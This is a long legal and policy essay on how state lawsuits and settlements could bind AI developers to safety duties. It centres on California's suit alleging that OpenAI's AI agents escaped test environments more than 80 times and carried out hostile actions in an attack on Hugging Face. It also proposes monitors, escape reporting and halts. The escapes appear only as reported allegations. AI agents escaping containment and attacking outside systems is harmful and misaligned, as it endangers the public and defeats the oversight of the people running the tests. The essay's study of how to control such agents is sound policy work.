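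Companies that expect to deal with a developer for years also have a reason to ask for conduct terms. In January 2025 a judge signed an agreement between Anthropic and a group of music publishers who had sued over song lyrics. Anthropic agreed to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from reproducing their lyrics and to apply them to new models. The agreement therefore covers future products, which the tobacco agreement and the Microsoft decree handled badly. In October 2025 Udio, which makes an AI music generator, settled with Universal Music and stopped letting users download the songs they had made. Both agreements protected the plaintiffs' own property. A music company can lose sales when a chatbot prints its lyrics, but a family that has settled gains nothing financially when a chatbot becomes safer for other children.

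Confidential settlements from 2026 may contain safety duties, because a family can ask for them in private. If Character.AI has promised Garcia to keep teenagers off its chatbots, that promise could protect many children. But other parents would not know to report a breach, and rival companies could not copy the term the way they copy the Federal Trade Commission's published orders. Even a strict safety duty would then work as a rule for only one company, and only while the family was able and willing to enforce it.

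## What are governments now asking courts to order, and what would make it bind?

A state can sue on behalf of the whole public and insist on a court order that anyone can read, whereas a bereaved family can ask a chatbot company for a safety rule only in exchange for settling its own claim. Ten states are now suing OpenAI, and between them they want judges to control how the company tests new models and how ChatGPT treats children. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on these requests, and no state appears to have settled.

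### California's suit over escaped agents

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The case is about the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which OpenAI lost control of AI agents during tests. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising strict control and constant oversight.

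The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove a practice fraudulent, the state only has to show that it was likely to deceive the public, not that anyone lost money. Much of the claim compares what OpenAI did with what it had promised. For example, the state alleges that the company never built the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). If that argument succeeds, a voluntary safety policy will have some legal force, but other developers could protect themselves by promising less.

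The second claim is public nuisance, an unreasonable and substantial interference with a right the public shares. Traditional examples include blocking a road or polluting a river. The state argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. If a judge agrees, the remedy is abatement, an order to remove the danger.

California is asking for broad orders against OpenAI. The company would have to stop the alleged unlawful practices, abate the nuisance, pay civil penalties, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An order that only required OpenAI to stop acting unfairly would add little to existing law. The useful details would have to come from settlement talks or a hearing on remedies.

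California also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on 30 September, and the state says it got "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI did tell the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of an incident, but the state cannot check that without the records. The lawsuit should help, because OpenAI will now have to produce relevant documents and let its employees testify under oath, unless it gets the case dismissed first.

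OpenAI replied that the state seems to have singled it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has found. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. These steps could persuade a judge that OpenAI needs less supervision. Its objection to being singled out is weaker, because a company cannot usually escape liability by pointing out that its competitors did the same.

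Four days before Bonta sued, a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). But private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property, and they cannot collect civil penalties, so the state has a much easier path.

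### Why California did not sue on the memorandum

California is suing OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, the only laws cited on the complaint's title page, and not for breach of the OpenAI memorandum. The choice makes sense because the memorandum has no penalty clause and only the nonprofit signed it, while the two statutes let the state sue the for-profit company directly. The state also avoids having to prove what "safety and security" means in the memorandum, which does not define it.

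No court has therefore tested the memorandum yet. It also seems to have given the state too little information, since the right to meet quarterly with OpenAI's senior staff evidently did not get Bonta the records he wanted.

### Florida and the eight other states

Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026, in Highlands County. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten counts, including negligence and strict liability, against five OpenAI entities and Altman personally. The state accuses them of releasing ChatGPT knowing it was harmful. In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction, which would bind OpenAI while the case continues.

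On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They coordinated the filings and use the same lawyers. They mainly allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that the states sued separately because they hope to try the cases before local juries.

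| Who is suing | Conduct terms | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Stop the alleged unlawful practices; abate the nuisance | Up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, restitution and profits |
| Florida | Develop no new models without independent safety guardrails; keep minors in the state off ChatGPT; collect no data from children under 13 without parental consent; stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety | Up to $10,000 per violation, damages and profits |
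| Eight other states | Delete data; possibly halt advanced testing until specific safeguards are in place | Civil penalties |

Florida also wants to limit ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and to stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, quotes the state's argument that OpenAI's leaders had publicly endorsed such limits and "asked the government to tie them to the mast". The argument is clever but a little unfair, because a company can sincerely support a rule that slows every developer and still object to an order that slows only itself.

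A Florida judge may also hesitate to regulate work that OpenAI does in California. In its June complaint, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs asked the court to stop harmful practices "in the State of Florida". An order to keep children in Florida off ChatGPT would fit that request, but an order to stop developing new models would affect OpenAI's customers everywhere.

The eight cases differ because state laws differ. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa has a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. Arkansas adds claims for negligence and defective design. Montana relies partly on a privacy law that forbids design features that "significantly increase, sustain, or extend" a minor's use of a service without consent. A judge could turn that prohibition into an order fairly easily, for instance by banning messages that urge a teenager who has said goodbye to keep talking.

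Ten courts could give OpenAI ten different orders. The company can change what ChatGPT says to a teenager in Montana, but it cannot train separate versions of a model to follow Iowa's and California's rules. The strictest order on testing or training would therefore tend to apply nationwide, even if the other nine courts had refused to issue it.

On the day of the eight filings, the Federal Trade Commission reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which compel a company to hand over information. According to an Axios report that Zweifel-Keegan quotes, each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency has not sued, and it has not accused either company of breaking the law. If it does accuse one, a consent order is a likely result.

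### How much could OpenAI have to pay?

California's law sets a maximum penalty of $2,500 for each violation but does not define a violation, so judges decide how to count. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sellers, the state's supreme court counted one violation per person, however many false statements that person heard. In a case against the retailer Overstock over misleading price comparisons, the trial judge counted violations by day instead of by customer. An appeals court upheld the resulting penalty of about $6.8 million in 2017.

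California's suit against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants is the most useful comparison. The trial judge counted misleading communications and found about 275,000 violations of two consumer protection laws. At $1,250 per violation, the penalties totaled $344 million. In 2022 an appeals court reduced this to $302 million because the state had too little evidence of what sales representatives had said in conversations with doctors.

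For OpenAI, how violations are counted matters far more than the amount per violation. The table shows the maximum if both defendants were liable for every violation. It includes the roughly 17,600 hostile actions that California attributes to the agents in the Hugging Face attack, according to Headwaters Wire.

| What the judge counts | Violations by each defendant | Maximum for both |
| --- | --- | --- |
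| Incidents | 80 | $400,000 |
| Days on which a misleading statement stayed public, for one year | 365 | $1.8 million |
| Hostile actions in the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Misled users, if there were one million | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

California has about 39 million people, so a million ChatGPT users in the state is a conservative estimate. With ten million users, the maximum would be $50 billion. But most users have probably never read anything about how OpenAI isolates its test agents, and the Johnson & Johnson appeal shows that the state needs evidence of what people were told. California would have a better argument for counting users if the misleading statement appeared somewhere they were likely to see it, such as a sign-up page.

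The judge can also set a penalty far below $2,500. The court must consider how serious, persistent and deliberate the misconduct was, and how much the defendant can afford. The constitutional ban on excessive fines also limits the penalty. No jury will decide the amount, because the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury when the government seeks penalties under this law. If the state wins on deception, a penalty in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars seems more likely than either extreme, though the judge could still count incidents.

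If OpenAI is worth about $750 billion, even $5 billion would be less than 1% of its value. What OpenAI would have to do afterwards matters more for safety.

### What would a binding safety order need?

The order would first need duties that an outsider can check. Suppose agents had escaped from Larkspur, the invented developer, during a test. A promise to use "adequate safeguards" would leave the parties arguing about the word "adequate", as Microsoft and the government argued for years about what its documentation had to contain. These duties would be easier to enforce:

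- Larkspur gives no agent under test a route to the public internet unless a named engineer has approved that route in writing.
- A person reviews every alert about a possible escape within 30 minutes, day or night, and can stop the test.
- Larkspur reports every confirmed escape to the state within 72 hours, including those that harmed nobody.

An inspector could check all three against network logs, staff records and incident files. But precise rules may not cover new dangers. An agent might reach the internet through another program that has permission to connect, so the order should also require Larkspur to keep agents from leaving the test environment by any route. The order could include further duties from Larkspur's own safety policy, as long as Larkspur needed the state's consent to weaken that policy.

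The second requirement is a monitor who can understand the evidence. There is little research on corporate monitors, given how often they are used. In 2009 the federal Government Accountability Office found that the Justice Department had no measures for judging whether its agreements not to prosecute companies, many of which included monitors, helped reduce corporate crime. Outsiders often can't judge either. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the public had no right to see a monitor's report on the bank HSBC, although the trial judge had wanted to release a redacted version.

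The best evidence on outside inspection comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where companies used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In a 2013 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan described an experiment in which, for a random group of plants, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The lesson for AI is fairly clear, even though a second inspector can measure smoke more easily than the adequacy of a test environment. Larkspur should pay for its monitor but should not be able to choose it or withhold payment.

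Letting a company report on its own compliance is riskier. The Justice Department let Boeing do this in January 2021, when it settled a criminal case over the 737 MAX after two crashes had killed 346 people. Three years later, two days before the agreement was due to end, a panel blew off a Boeing plane in flight. In May 2024 the department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up a proper anti-fraud programme. A monitor might not have prevented the accident, since the programme concerned fraud rather than manufacturing, but might have alerted the government to the breach sooner.

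Companies also resist monitors. After a judge found that Apple had conspired to raise the price of e-books, she appointed the lawyer Michael Bromwich in 2013 to review its antitrust compliance for two years. Apple objected to his fees and his requests to interview senior executives, and fought his appointment until an appeals court ruled against it in 2015. A developer that delayed an AI monitor that long could release several generations of models. The order should list the monitor's powers and require a judge to settle any dispute over access within a few days.

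It would be hard to find enough suitable people, because most engineers who could inspect a leading developer's tests have worked for one, own shares in one or hope to join one. OpenAI's voluntary programme of outside assessors could be a starting point. A settlement could require OpenAI to keep such assessors, let the state approve them and allow them to report directly to the court. That would make it harder for OpenAI to dismiss them if they found something embarrassing.

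The monitor would also need access to unreleased models. California alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with its models. A monitor who saw only the finished product would miss that stage, which is when the agents escaped. But anyone who stole the monitor's credentials might reach the company's most dangerous models. The monitor could therefore work in an office on the developer's campus, as Microsoft's technical committee did. It could also use only the developer's computers and take no copies away. The order should let the state use the monitor's findings in court, which the Microsoft decree did not allow.

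California's standard penalties for disobeying an order are too low to matter much to a large AI company. A court can impose up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a year of disobedience could cost about $2.2 million. By comparison, if delaying a model by three months costs a company $2 billion in sales, each day of delay costs about $22 million. The fine for contempt is only $1,000, though a judge can also jail individuals.

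A settlement could fix this by setting its own penalties, as many environmental decrees do with daily amounts that rise the longer a breach lasts. For AI, a halt would probably work better than a fine. If Larkspur's agents escaped, the company would have to stop similar tests until the monitor confirmed that it had fixed the cause. That would give the company a strong reason to fix the problem quickly, but also a reason to hide small escapes. The penalty for failing to report an escape should therefore be much more severe than a short halt. California's complaint shows why the company should not decide alone when to resume. OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September, according to Headwaters Wire, and ended it six days later.

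Finally, the order would have to change as the technology does. California judges can modify an injunction when the facts or the law have changed materially, or when justice requires it, but going to court over each new kind of model would be slow. The parties could instead put the technical rules in an appendix and revise it every six months on the monitor's advice. If they disagreed, the old rules would stay in force until a judge decided, so neither side could weaken them by refusing to negotiate. The monitor could also impose a temporary rule in an emergency, subject to prompt review. Five years with a possible extension might be a reasonable term, because the testing methods in a twenty-year order would probably be outdated long before it expired.

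A judge would be unlikely to impose this whole system after a trial, especially the halts and the regular revisions. But OpenAI could agree to all of it in a consent decree, which can go further than a contested judgment. The prospect of a very large penalty gives OpenAI some reason to negotiate, and an early loss on Florida's motion would give it another.

### Could nuisance law or free speech stop an order?

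Courts disagree about how far public nuisance law reaches. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. California's courts have applied it more broadly. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous, but limited their liability to houses built before 1951.

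California's claim against OpenAI avoids part of this problem because it is mostly about OpenAI's own tests, not about what customers did with a product. It is more like a case against a factory that keeps leaking chemicals onto its neighbours' land. OpenAI may respond that it has fixed the problem, so there is nothing left to abate. An injunction under the Unfair Competition Law likewise requires some risk that the misconduct will recur. With more than 80 incidents on record, the state has a good answer, but it will become less persuasive if OpenAI goes a year without another incident.

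Free speech is a minor obstacle to rules about testing. A cyberattack is not protected expression, and an order to isolate test agents restricts OpenAI's conduct rather than its speech. The obstacle is slightly greater for the deception claim, because OpenAI may argue that its statements about safety are part of a public debate. Nike made a similar argument after a California activist sued it under the Unfair Competition Law over statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's supreme court held that such statements could count as commercial speech, which the First Amendment does not protect when it is false or misleading. The US Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but dismissed the case without deciding the issue.

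Florida's request about first-person language is the most vulnerable because it would dictate how ChatGPT phrases lawful answers to adults as well as children. At an early stage of the Character.AI case in 2025, a federal judge declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but another court could disagree. Florida would be safer asking OpenAI to tell users regularly that they are talking to a machine.

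### Could the federal government block the states?

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened some states' federal broadband funding and called for legislation to replace state AI laws with a national policy, while leaving child safety laws alone. The order cannot itself preempt state law, because only the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation can. The ten states are also relying mainly on general laws about deception, dangerous products and nuisance, which are not specific to AI.

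Congress could preempt these cases but has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on enforcing many state AI laws. Despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic, a broad AI bill had still not passed Congress when California sued, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026). The effect of any such law would depend on how it treated general consumer protection statutes. One compromise senators discussed in 2025 would have spared those statutes unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. OpenAI could easily argue that an order to halt its testing imposed such a burden.

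A change in the law can also undo an order a state has already won. In August 2020 a San Francisco judge ordered Uber and Lyft to stop treating their California drivers as independent contractors, in a case the state had brought partly under the Unfair Competition Law. An appeals court upheld the order that October. The order had not yet taken effect when, less than two weeks later, California voters approved a measure that the companies had paid to promote and that let them keep using contractors.

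A promise made in a settlement might be more likely to survive a new federal law than a pending claim. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), members of a frequent flyer programme sued after the airline changed its rules. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted their claims under a state consumer protection statute, but let them sue for breach of contract because the airline had taken on those obligations itself. A court might be less willing to enforce a promise that a state obtained by suing than one a company made to its customers. OpenAI could also ask a judge to modify a decree because the law had changed. Still, the ruling gives the states a reason to settle before Congress acts and OpenAI a reason to wait.

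## Is it legitimate to make rules by settlement?

If California and OpenAI settle, the terms could change how every leading developer tests its models, although no legislature would have voted on them. Scholars have argued about this way of making rules since the tobacco cases. Many of their objections are sound, but each applies much more to some settlements than to others.

### Do settlements bypass legislatures and the public?

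A legislature normally makes the rules for an industry after a public debate, or gives the job to an agency. A US federal agency usually has to publish a draft rule, accept public comments and explain its final version, which a court can strike down. A settlement with one large company can work much like a rule, because the company's competitors expect officials to ask the same of them. Yet the negotiators often don't have to consult anyone else. Critics conclude that officials can use settlements to impose policies that would not have survived the normal process.

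The economist W. Kip Viscusi made this case about tobacco in *Regulation through Litigation* (2002), which he edited. In his view, the 1998 agreement was in effect a tax on smokers that no legislature had passed. Andrew Morriss, Bruce Yandle and Andrew Dorchak extended the criticism to federal agencies in *Regulation by Litigation* (2009). One of their examples is a 1998 settlement between the Environmental Protection Agency and seven makers of diesel engines. The agency had accused them of programming truck engines to pollute less in official tests than on the highway. Most of the manufacturers agreed to meet the 2004 emission limits by October 2002, 15 months early. Trucking companies, which could have commented on a new rule, had no part in the settlement, and many rushed to buy older engines before the deadline.

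According to Turk's *Regulation by Settlement*, the same thing happened in finance after the 2008 crisis. Federal agencies collected about $50 billion from banks over how the banks had packaged and sold mortgages, using a theory of liability that went far beyond the reforms Congress had passed. If the agencies had put the same standard into written guidance, they would have needed a formal cost-benefit analysis, and a court could have reviewed the guidance. Judges rarely ruled on the legal theories behind such settlements, but when they did, the agencies quite often lost.

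Defenders reply that officials who settle are still accountable. Voters elect most attorneys general, and a legislature that dislikes a settlement can usually pass a law to override it. Lawsuits can also make progress when legislators are stuck. Congress took eleven years after the tobacco agreement to regulate cigarettes, and by November 2026 it had not passed a broad AI law.

Lawsuits can also bring out facts that legislators need. In *Holding Bishops Accountable* (2008), the legal scholar Timothy Lytton argued that lawsuits over sexual abuse by Catholic priests uncovered what the church had known and pushed both bishops and public officials to act. Wendy Wagner argued in *When All Else Fails* (2007) that manufacturers of dangerous products know much more about the risks than regulators do, and that a plaintiff's lawyer can sometimes force them to hand over documents that an agency would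 struggle to get.

This is a good defence of lawsuits but a weaker one of settlements, because a company that settles early can stop handing over documents. The public can read the tobacco industry's files largely because the states made publication a condition of their settlement. If California settled with OpenAI next month without a similar condition, the public might never learn much more about the 80 or so incidents in which agents escaped the company's control.

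Turk thinks critics exaggerate the threat that making rules by settlement poses to the rule of law. Settlements let regulators keep up with markets that change quickly, but they also leave the legal standard unclear and can encourage agencies to overreach. He concludes that whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks depends on the case. The argument about speed is stronger for AI than for banking, since a rule that took three years to write might describe models that are no longer in use.

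### Should a private bargain replace a public ruling?

Fiss (1984), in *Against Settlement*, objected to settlement for a different reason. He thought courts should interpret and enforce the law as well as resolve disputes, and a settlement ends the dispute without establishing what the law required. He compared settlement to plea bargaining. A poor plaintiff may accept too little because she cannot afford to wait, and whoever signs for a large group may not speak for its members. A judge who later has to enforce or change the deal has no findings of fact to work from. Fiss reached the fairly moderate conclusion that settlement is not preferable to judgment as a general practice.

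The dispute over Google's project to scan millions of library books shows how a settlement can hurt the public. Authors and publishers sued, and Google agreed to pay them and share future revenue. A judge rejected the deal in 2011, partly because it would have changed how copyright worked without Congress's approval. The case continued, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that scanning books to make them searchable was fair use. Lemley and Noti-Victor (2025) point out in *Anticompetitive Acquiescence* that anyone can rely on that ruling, including AI developers who copy books to train their models. Under the settlement, only Google would have had clear permission. But the public also lost a benefit of the deal, which would have let people read up to 20% of many books for free.

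The usual answer to Fiss is that settlements have public benefits of their own, as Issacharoff and Klonoff argue at length in *The Public Value of Settlement*. Settlements free people from a conflict they no longer want, save courts time, and save enforcement agencies money, so the agencies can take on other cases. A trial can also ruin even the winner. The medical laboratory LabMD defeated an FTC order in court, but Dishman notes that the cost of litigation had already put it out of business.

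Fiss also assumes that a trial will answer the important question, but it may not, as in Musk's case against OpenAI. An answer can take years, as it did in the Google search case. For AI safety, a ruling five years late may be less useful than a decent settlement now. But judges will need a ruling on chatbots and free speech for decades, so settling the Character.AI case was a real loss.

Some critics would at least make companies admit what they did. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, objected to settlements in which a bank paid a large sum without admitting or denying the charges. Turk doubts that admissions would change much. When regulators accuse a whole industry of the same misconduct, an admission carries little stigma, and investors barely reacted when some banks pleaded guilty to rigging financial benchmarks. But an admission can also provide useful information. If OpenAI agreed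 to a detailed public account of how its agents escaped, other developers could learn from it, and a judge who later had to interpret the settlement would know what problem it was meant to solve.

### Can a company settle in order to hurt its rivals?

A company sometimes settles a case it would probably win, or pays for something the law may let it take for free. Lemley and Noti-Victor think one reason is that the resulting rule may cost its competitors more. They call this "anticompetitive acquiescence".

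Suppose a state asks Larkspur, the invented developer, to have staff watch its test models day and night, at a cost of $40 million a year. Larkspur makes $1 billion a year in profit, while Finch, an invented startup, makes $30 million and would need the same number of staff. If Finch closed, Larkspur would gain its customers, face less pressure on prices and earn another $60 million a year.

| What happens | Larkspur's yearly profit | Finch's yearly profit |
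| --- | --- | --- |
| Larkspur refuses and wins in court | $1 billion | $30 million |
| Larkspur agrees, and the duty binds only Larkspur | $960 million | $30 million |
| Larkspur agrees, and officials then expect the same from Finch | $1.02 billion | None, because Finch would lose $10 million a year and closes |

Larkspur therefore does better by agreeing to the duty than by winning in court, if officials extend the duty to Finch. This depends on monitoring costing both companies about the same amount. If it instead cost 1% of sales, and Finch had sales of $200 million, Finch would pay only $2 million and survive.

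Lemley and Noti-Victor see this mechanism in the market for training data. Large developers such as OpenAI and Amazon pay some publishers for content, while AI companies argue in dozens of lawsuits that training on such content is fair use. This is odd because each paid licence weakens the fair use defence for every developer. A court deciding on fair use considers whether the copying harms a market for the work, and a paid licence is evidence that such a market exists. OpenAI can afford the fees, but a startup might not, and the largest companies trained their early models without paying.

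The clearest evidence of intent to limit competition comes from internet radio. Yahoo negotiated royalty rates with the record industry's trade association, and regulators used that deal as a benchmark for everyone's rates. Mark Cuban, who had worked on the deal at Yahoo, later said it was "designed so that there would be less competition". Small stations couldn't afford the rates, and Congress intervened in 2002.

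Most cases are much less clear. A company may settle because it fears losing, and Lemley and Noti-Victor accept that harm to rivals may be only a bonus. Google faced possible damages of tens of billions of dollars over its book scanning, which was reason enough to settle. Lemley also has an interest in the debate. He represents Stability AI, a defendant in one of the copyright suits, and he argued for the book settlement when Google was his client.

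In ProMarket's *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism* (2026), Shishene Jing disputes the prediction about startups, arguing that a precedent requiring licences would do small companies little harm in practice because copyright owners have little reason to sue a startup with no money. This is persuasive for very small companies, but a startup becomes worth suing as it grows, and investors will consider that before they invest. The argument is also weaker for rules that public officials enforce, because officials care about more than the money they can recover. The FTC pursued Rytr and Texas pursued Pieces Technologies, although neither was a very large company.

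Critics have accused Meta of the same tactic, but judges and officials can address the risk without proving Meta's motive. A judge can ask how a settlement would affect companies outside it and let those companies comment. Lemley and Noti-Victor also want companies to tell antitrust officials about settlements with competitors, and courts to give private deals less weight when deciding what the law requires of everyone else. Officials could reduce the harm further by basing duties on what a model can do, so that a startup with a harmless product would not need night staff like Larkspur's.

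### Should a few states make rules for the whole country?

Many states may sign a settlement, but usually only a few attorneys general negotiate it. Dishman objects that these few answer to voters in their own states while setting standards for everyone. An attorney general may accept a rule that helps local consumers even if it slows innovation elsewhere. One who hopes to become governor may care more about a large payment than about careful conduct terms, because the payment goes in the headline of the press release.

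The agreements with OpenAI show the problem. Almost nine in ten Americans cannot vote for California's attorney general. Delaware has only about a million people, but its attorney general had a say in the structure of a company whose products are used worldwide. If the two states made a mistake, voters in other states could not remove either official.

But OpenAI chose to base itself in those two states, and it consented to the terms. In a multistate case, any state that dislikes the deal can refuse to join, as Florida and New Mexico did with Meta. Attorneys general are also harder for an industry to control than a single federal agency, because lobbyists have to win over many offices and the group of attorneys general changes from case to case. Dishman warns that this advantage may shrink if lobbyists concentrate on the few officials who usually lead these cases.

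In data protection, Dishman finds that states' settlements are usually more specific than the FTC's, which makes them easier to obey. But different groups of states can make conflicting demands, and no permanent body checks what happens after a settlement. A small company may also be unable to find the terms, which are often scattered across several states' websites.

Dishman would let states keep making rules by settlement, but she proposes that they publish draft settlements for comment, perhaps on the website of their national association, and seek a judge's approval for every final version. She also wants them to publish their complaints and explain why they close investigations without acting, so that other companies can see what was acceptable. Where a state has the power to write regulations, she would rather it used that power than relied on settlements alone. California's attorney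 general did this under the state's privacy law, and the resulting rules apply to every company the law covers, not just those the state has taken action against.

### What if the two sides want the same result?

A settlement normally involves some conflict, which limits what each side can get. If a government and its supposed opponent want the same thing, they can use a lawsuit to obtain a policy that no legislature would pass. Kranz (2026), in *A Department Untethered*, describes several recent cases of this kind involving the US government:

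| Case | What the two sides agreed | What happened in court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas tuition, June 2025 | To strike down a state law that let some undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition fees for residents | The judge agreed the same day |
| Churches and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), July 2025 | That a ban on political campaigning by charities does not cover speech in worship services | The judge refused in March 2026 because the court had no jurisdiction |
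| Florida and the Department of Homeland Security, January 2026 | That a Biden-era immigration policy was unlawful, and that the department would adopt nothing similar for 15 years | The judge signed the decree within a week |
| TotalEnergies, March 2026 | That the government would pay the company nearly $1 billion to give up two offshore wind leases and invest the same sum in oil and gas | Nobody had sued, so no judge was involved |
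| President Trump and the IRS, May 2026 | To create a fund of nearly $1.8 billion for people who say the previous administration used the government against them | Trump dropped the suit two days before the parties had to show that they were really opponents; the judge reopened it 11 days later |

The Texas case is the most worrying for state laws on AI. Some Texas legislators had tried and failed for years to repeal the tuition law. The Justice Department then sued Texas, and the state's attorney general joined it the same day in asking the judge to strike down the law. A senior department official later said that after 24 years "we got rid of it in six hours". A nonprofit group asked to defend the law, but the judge refused, and the group appealed. Minnesota, by contrast, fought a similar federal suit over its own law, and a court dismissed the suit in March 2026. The Justice Department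 could use the same method against a state AI law if the state's attorney general also disliked the law.

The government has some answers. Voters elect a president to change policy, and an attorney general who sincerely believes a law is unconstitutional has a reasonable case for not defending it. In Texas, the judge rejected the nonprofit group's legal argument as well as its request to take part. Earlier administrations also faced accusations of friendly settlements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complained for years about "sue and settle", in which environmental groups sued agencies that, it said, were happy to give them what they wanted.

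Kranz thinks most of those earlier cases were different. The agency had often missed a legal deadline, and the settlement only required it to start writing a rule, with public comment. She cites a 2014 study by Ben Tyson, which found that industry sought specific policy results through settlements far more often than environmental groups did. Kranz chose her examples to illustrate a pattern and did not measure how common such deals have become. The Florida decree goes well beyond setting a timetable. Unless a court changes it, it will bind whoever is president until 2041.

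Justice Department policy discourages agreements like that. In 1986 Edwin Meese, Ronald Reagan's attorney general, told the department's lawyers that they should not ordinarily sign decrees that would take away an agency's discretion or bind later administrations. Randolph Moss, a senior official under Bill Clinton, disagreed with some of Meese's constitutional reasoning in 1999, but concluded that a settlement could not be used to avoid procedures that Congress had required. Both memos are still in force, but they are only internal guidance, so nobody can enforce them in court.

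Kranz suggests that a future administration turn important parts of the department's manual into binding regulations. She also suggests that Congress consider putting parts of the two memos into law, with a way to enforce them. Until then, she thinks the best protection is outsiders who ask to join a case or send the judge a brief. In the IRS case, former officials and public interest groups questioned whether the two sides were really opponents before the judge raised the issue herself, and 35 former federal judges later asked her to reopen the case. None of this helps when a deal never reaches a court, as with TotalEnergies.

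Kranz also points to a pending case against the AI company xAI. In April 2026 the civil rights group NAACP sued xAI over gas turbines that power a data centre in Mississippi, alleging that the company was running them without the required permits. A month later the Justice Department told the court that it might intervene, citing a national interest in "global AI dominance". If the department intervenes, it could push for a settlement that suits the company.

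### Which safeguards help?

No single safeguard deals with all these objections. A judge's approval, for example, does little for people who wanted a ruling, because the judge approves the deal without deciding who was right.

| Objection | Published terms | Review by a judge | A hearing for outsiders | An expiry date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It bypasses legislatures and the public | Help a little, but usually come too late | Helps little, because judges rarely ask if a policy is wise | Helps a lot if the terms can still change | Helps, because lawmakers can reconsider |
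| It replaces a public ruling | Help if they include agreed facts | Helps little | Helps little | Helps little |
| It hurts rivals | Help rivals and antitrust officials spot the problem | Helps if the judge considers other companies | Helps a lot | May come after the rivals have closed |
| A few states decide for everyone | Help a little | Helps a little | Helps if people in other states can take part | Helps a little |
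| The two sides are not really opponents | Help little on their own | Helps only if the judge checks for a real dispute | Helps most, because somebody can defend the other side | Helps later administrations if the term is short |

A hearing for outsiders is the most widely useful safeguard, but the OpenAI memorandum, Meta's settlement and the FTC's cancellation of the Rytr order all went ahead without one.

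Public comments do not guarantee a better settlement. Dishman finds that the FTC rarely changes a settlement after the public comments on it, probably because the company has already agreed to the text. The Microsoft decree did change, but a judge had to decide whether that decree was in the public interest. Comments are therefore likely to matter more if a judge has to consider them, or if officials ask for them before the company signs.

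Turk prefers supervision of settlements by senior executive branch officials to stricter review by judges. These officials can compare settlements across agencies, which a judge with one case cannot do. But Turk was writing in 2017 about agencies that might go too far on their own. Such supervision does little when the White House itself wants the settlement, so the cases of 2025 and 2026 strengthen the argument for outside review.

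A 30-day public comment period would improve the procedure for a settlement between California and OpenAI without delaying it much. Hugging Face, smaller developers and people in other states could object before the terms took effect.
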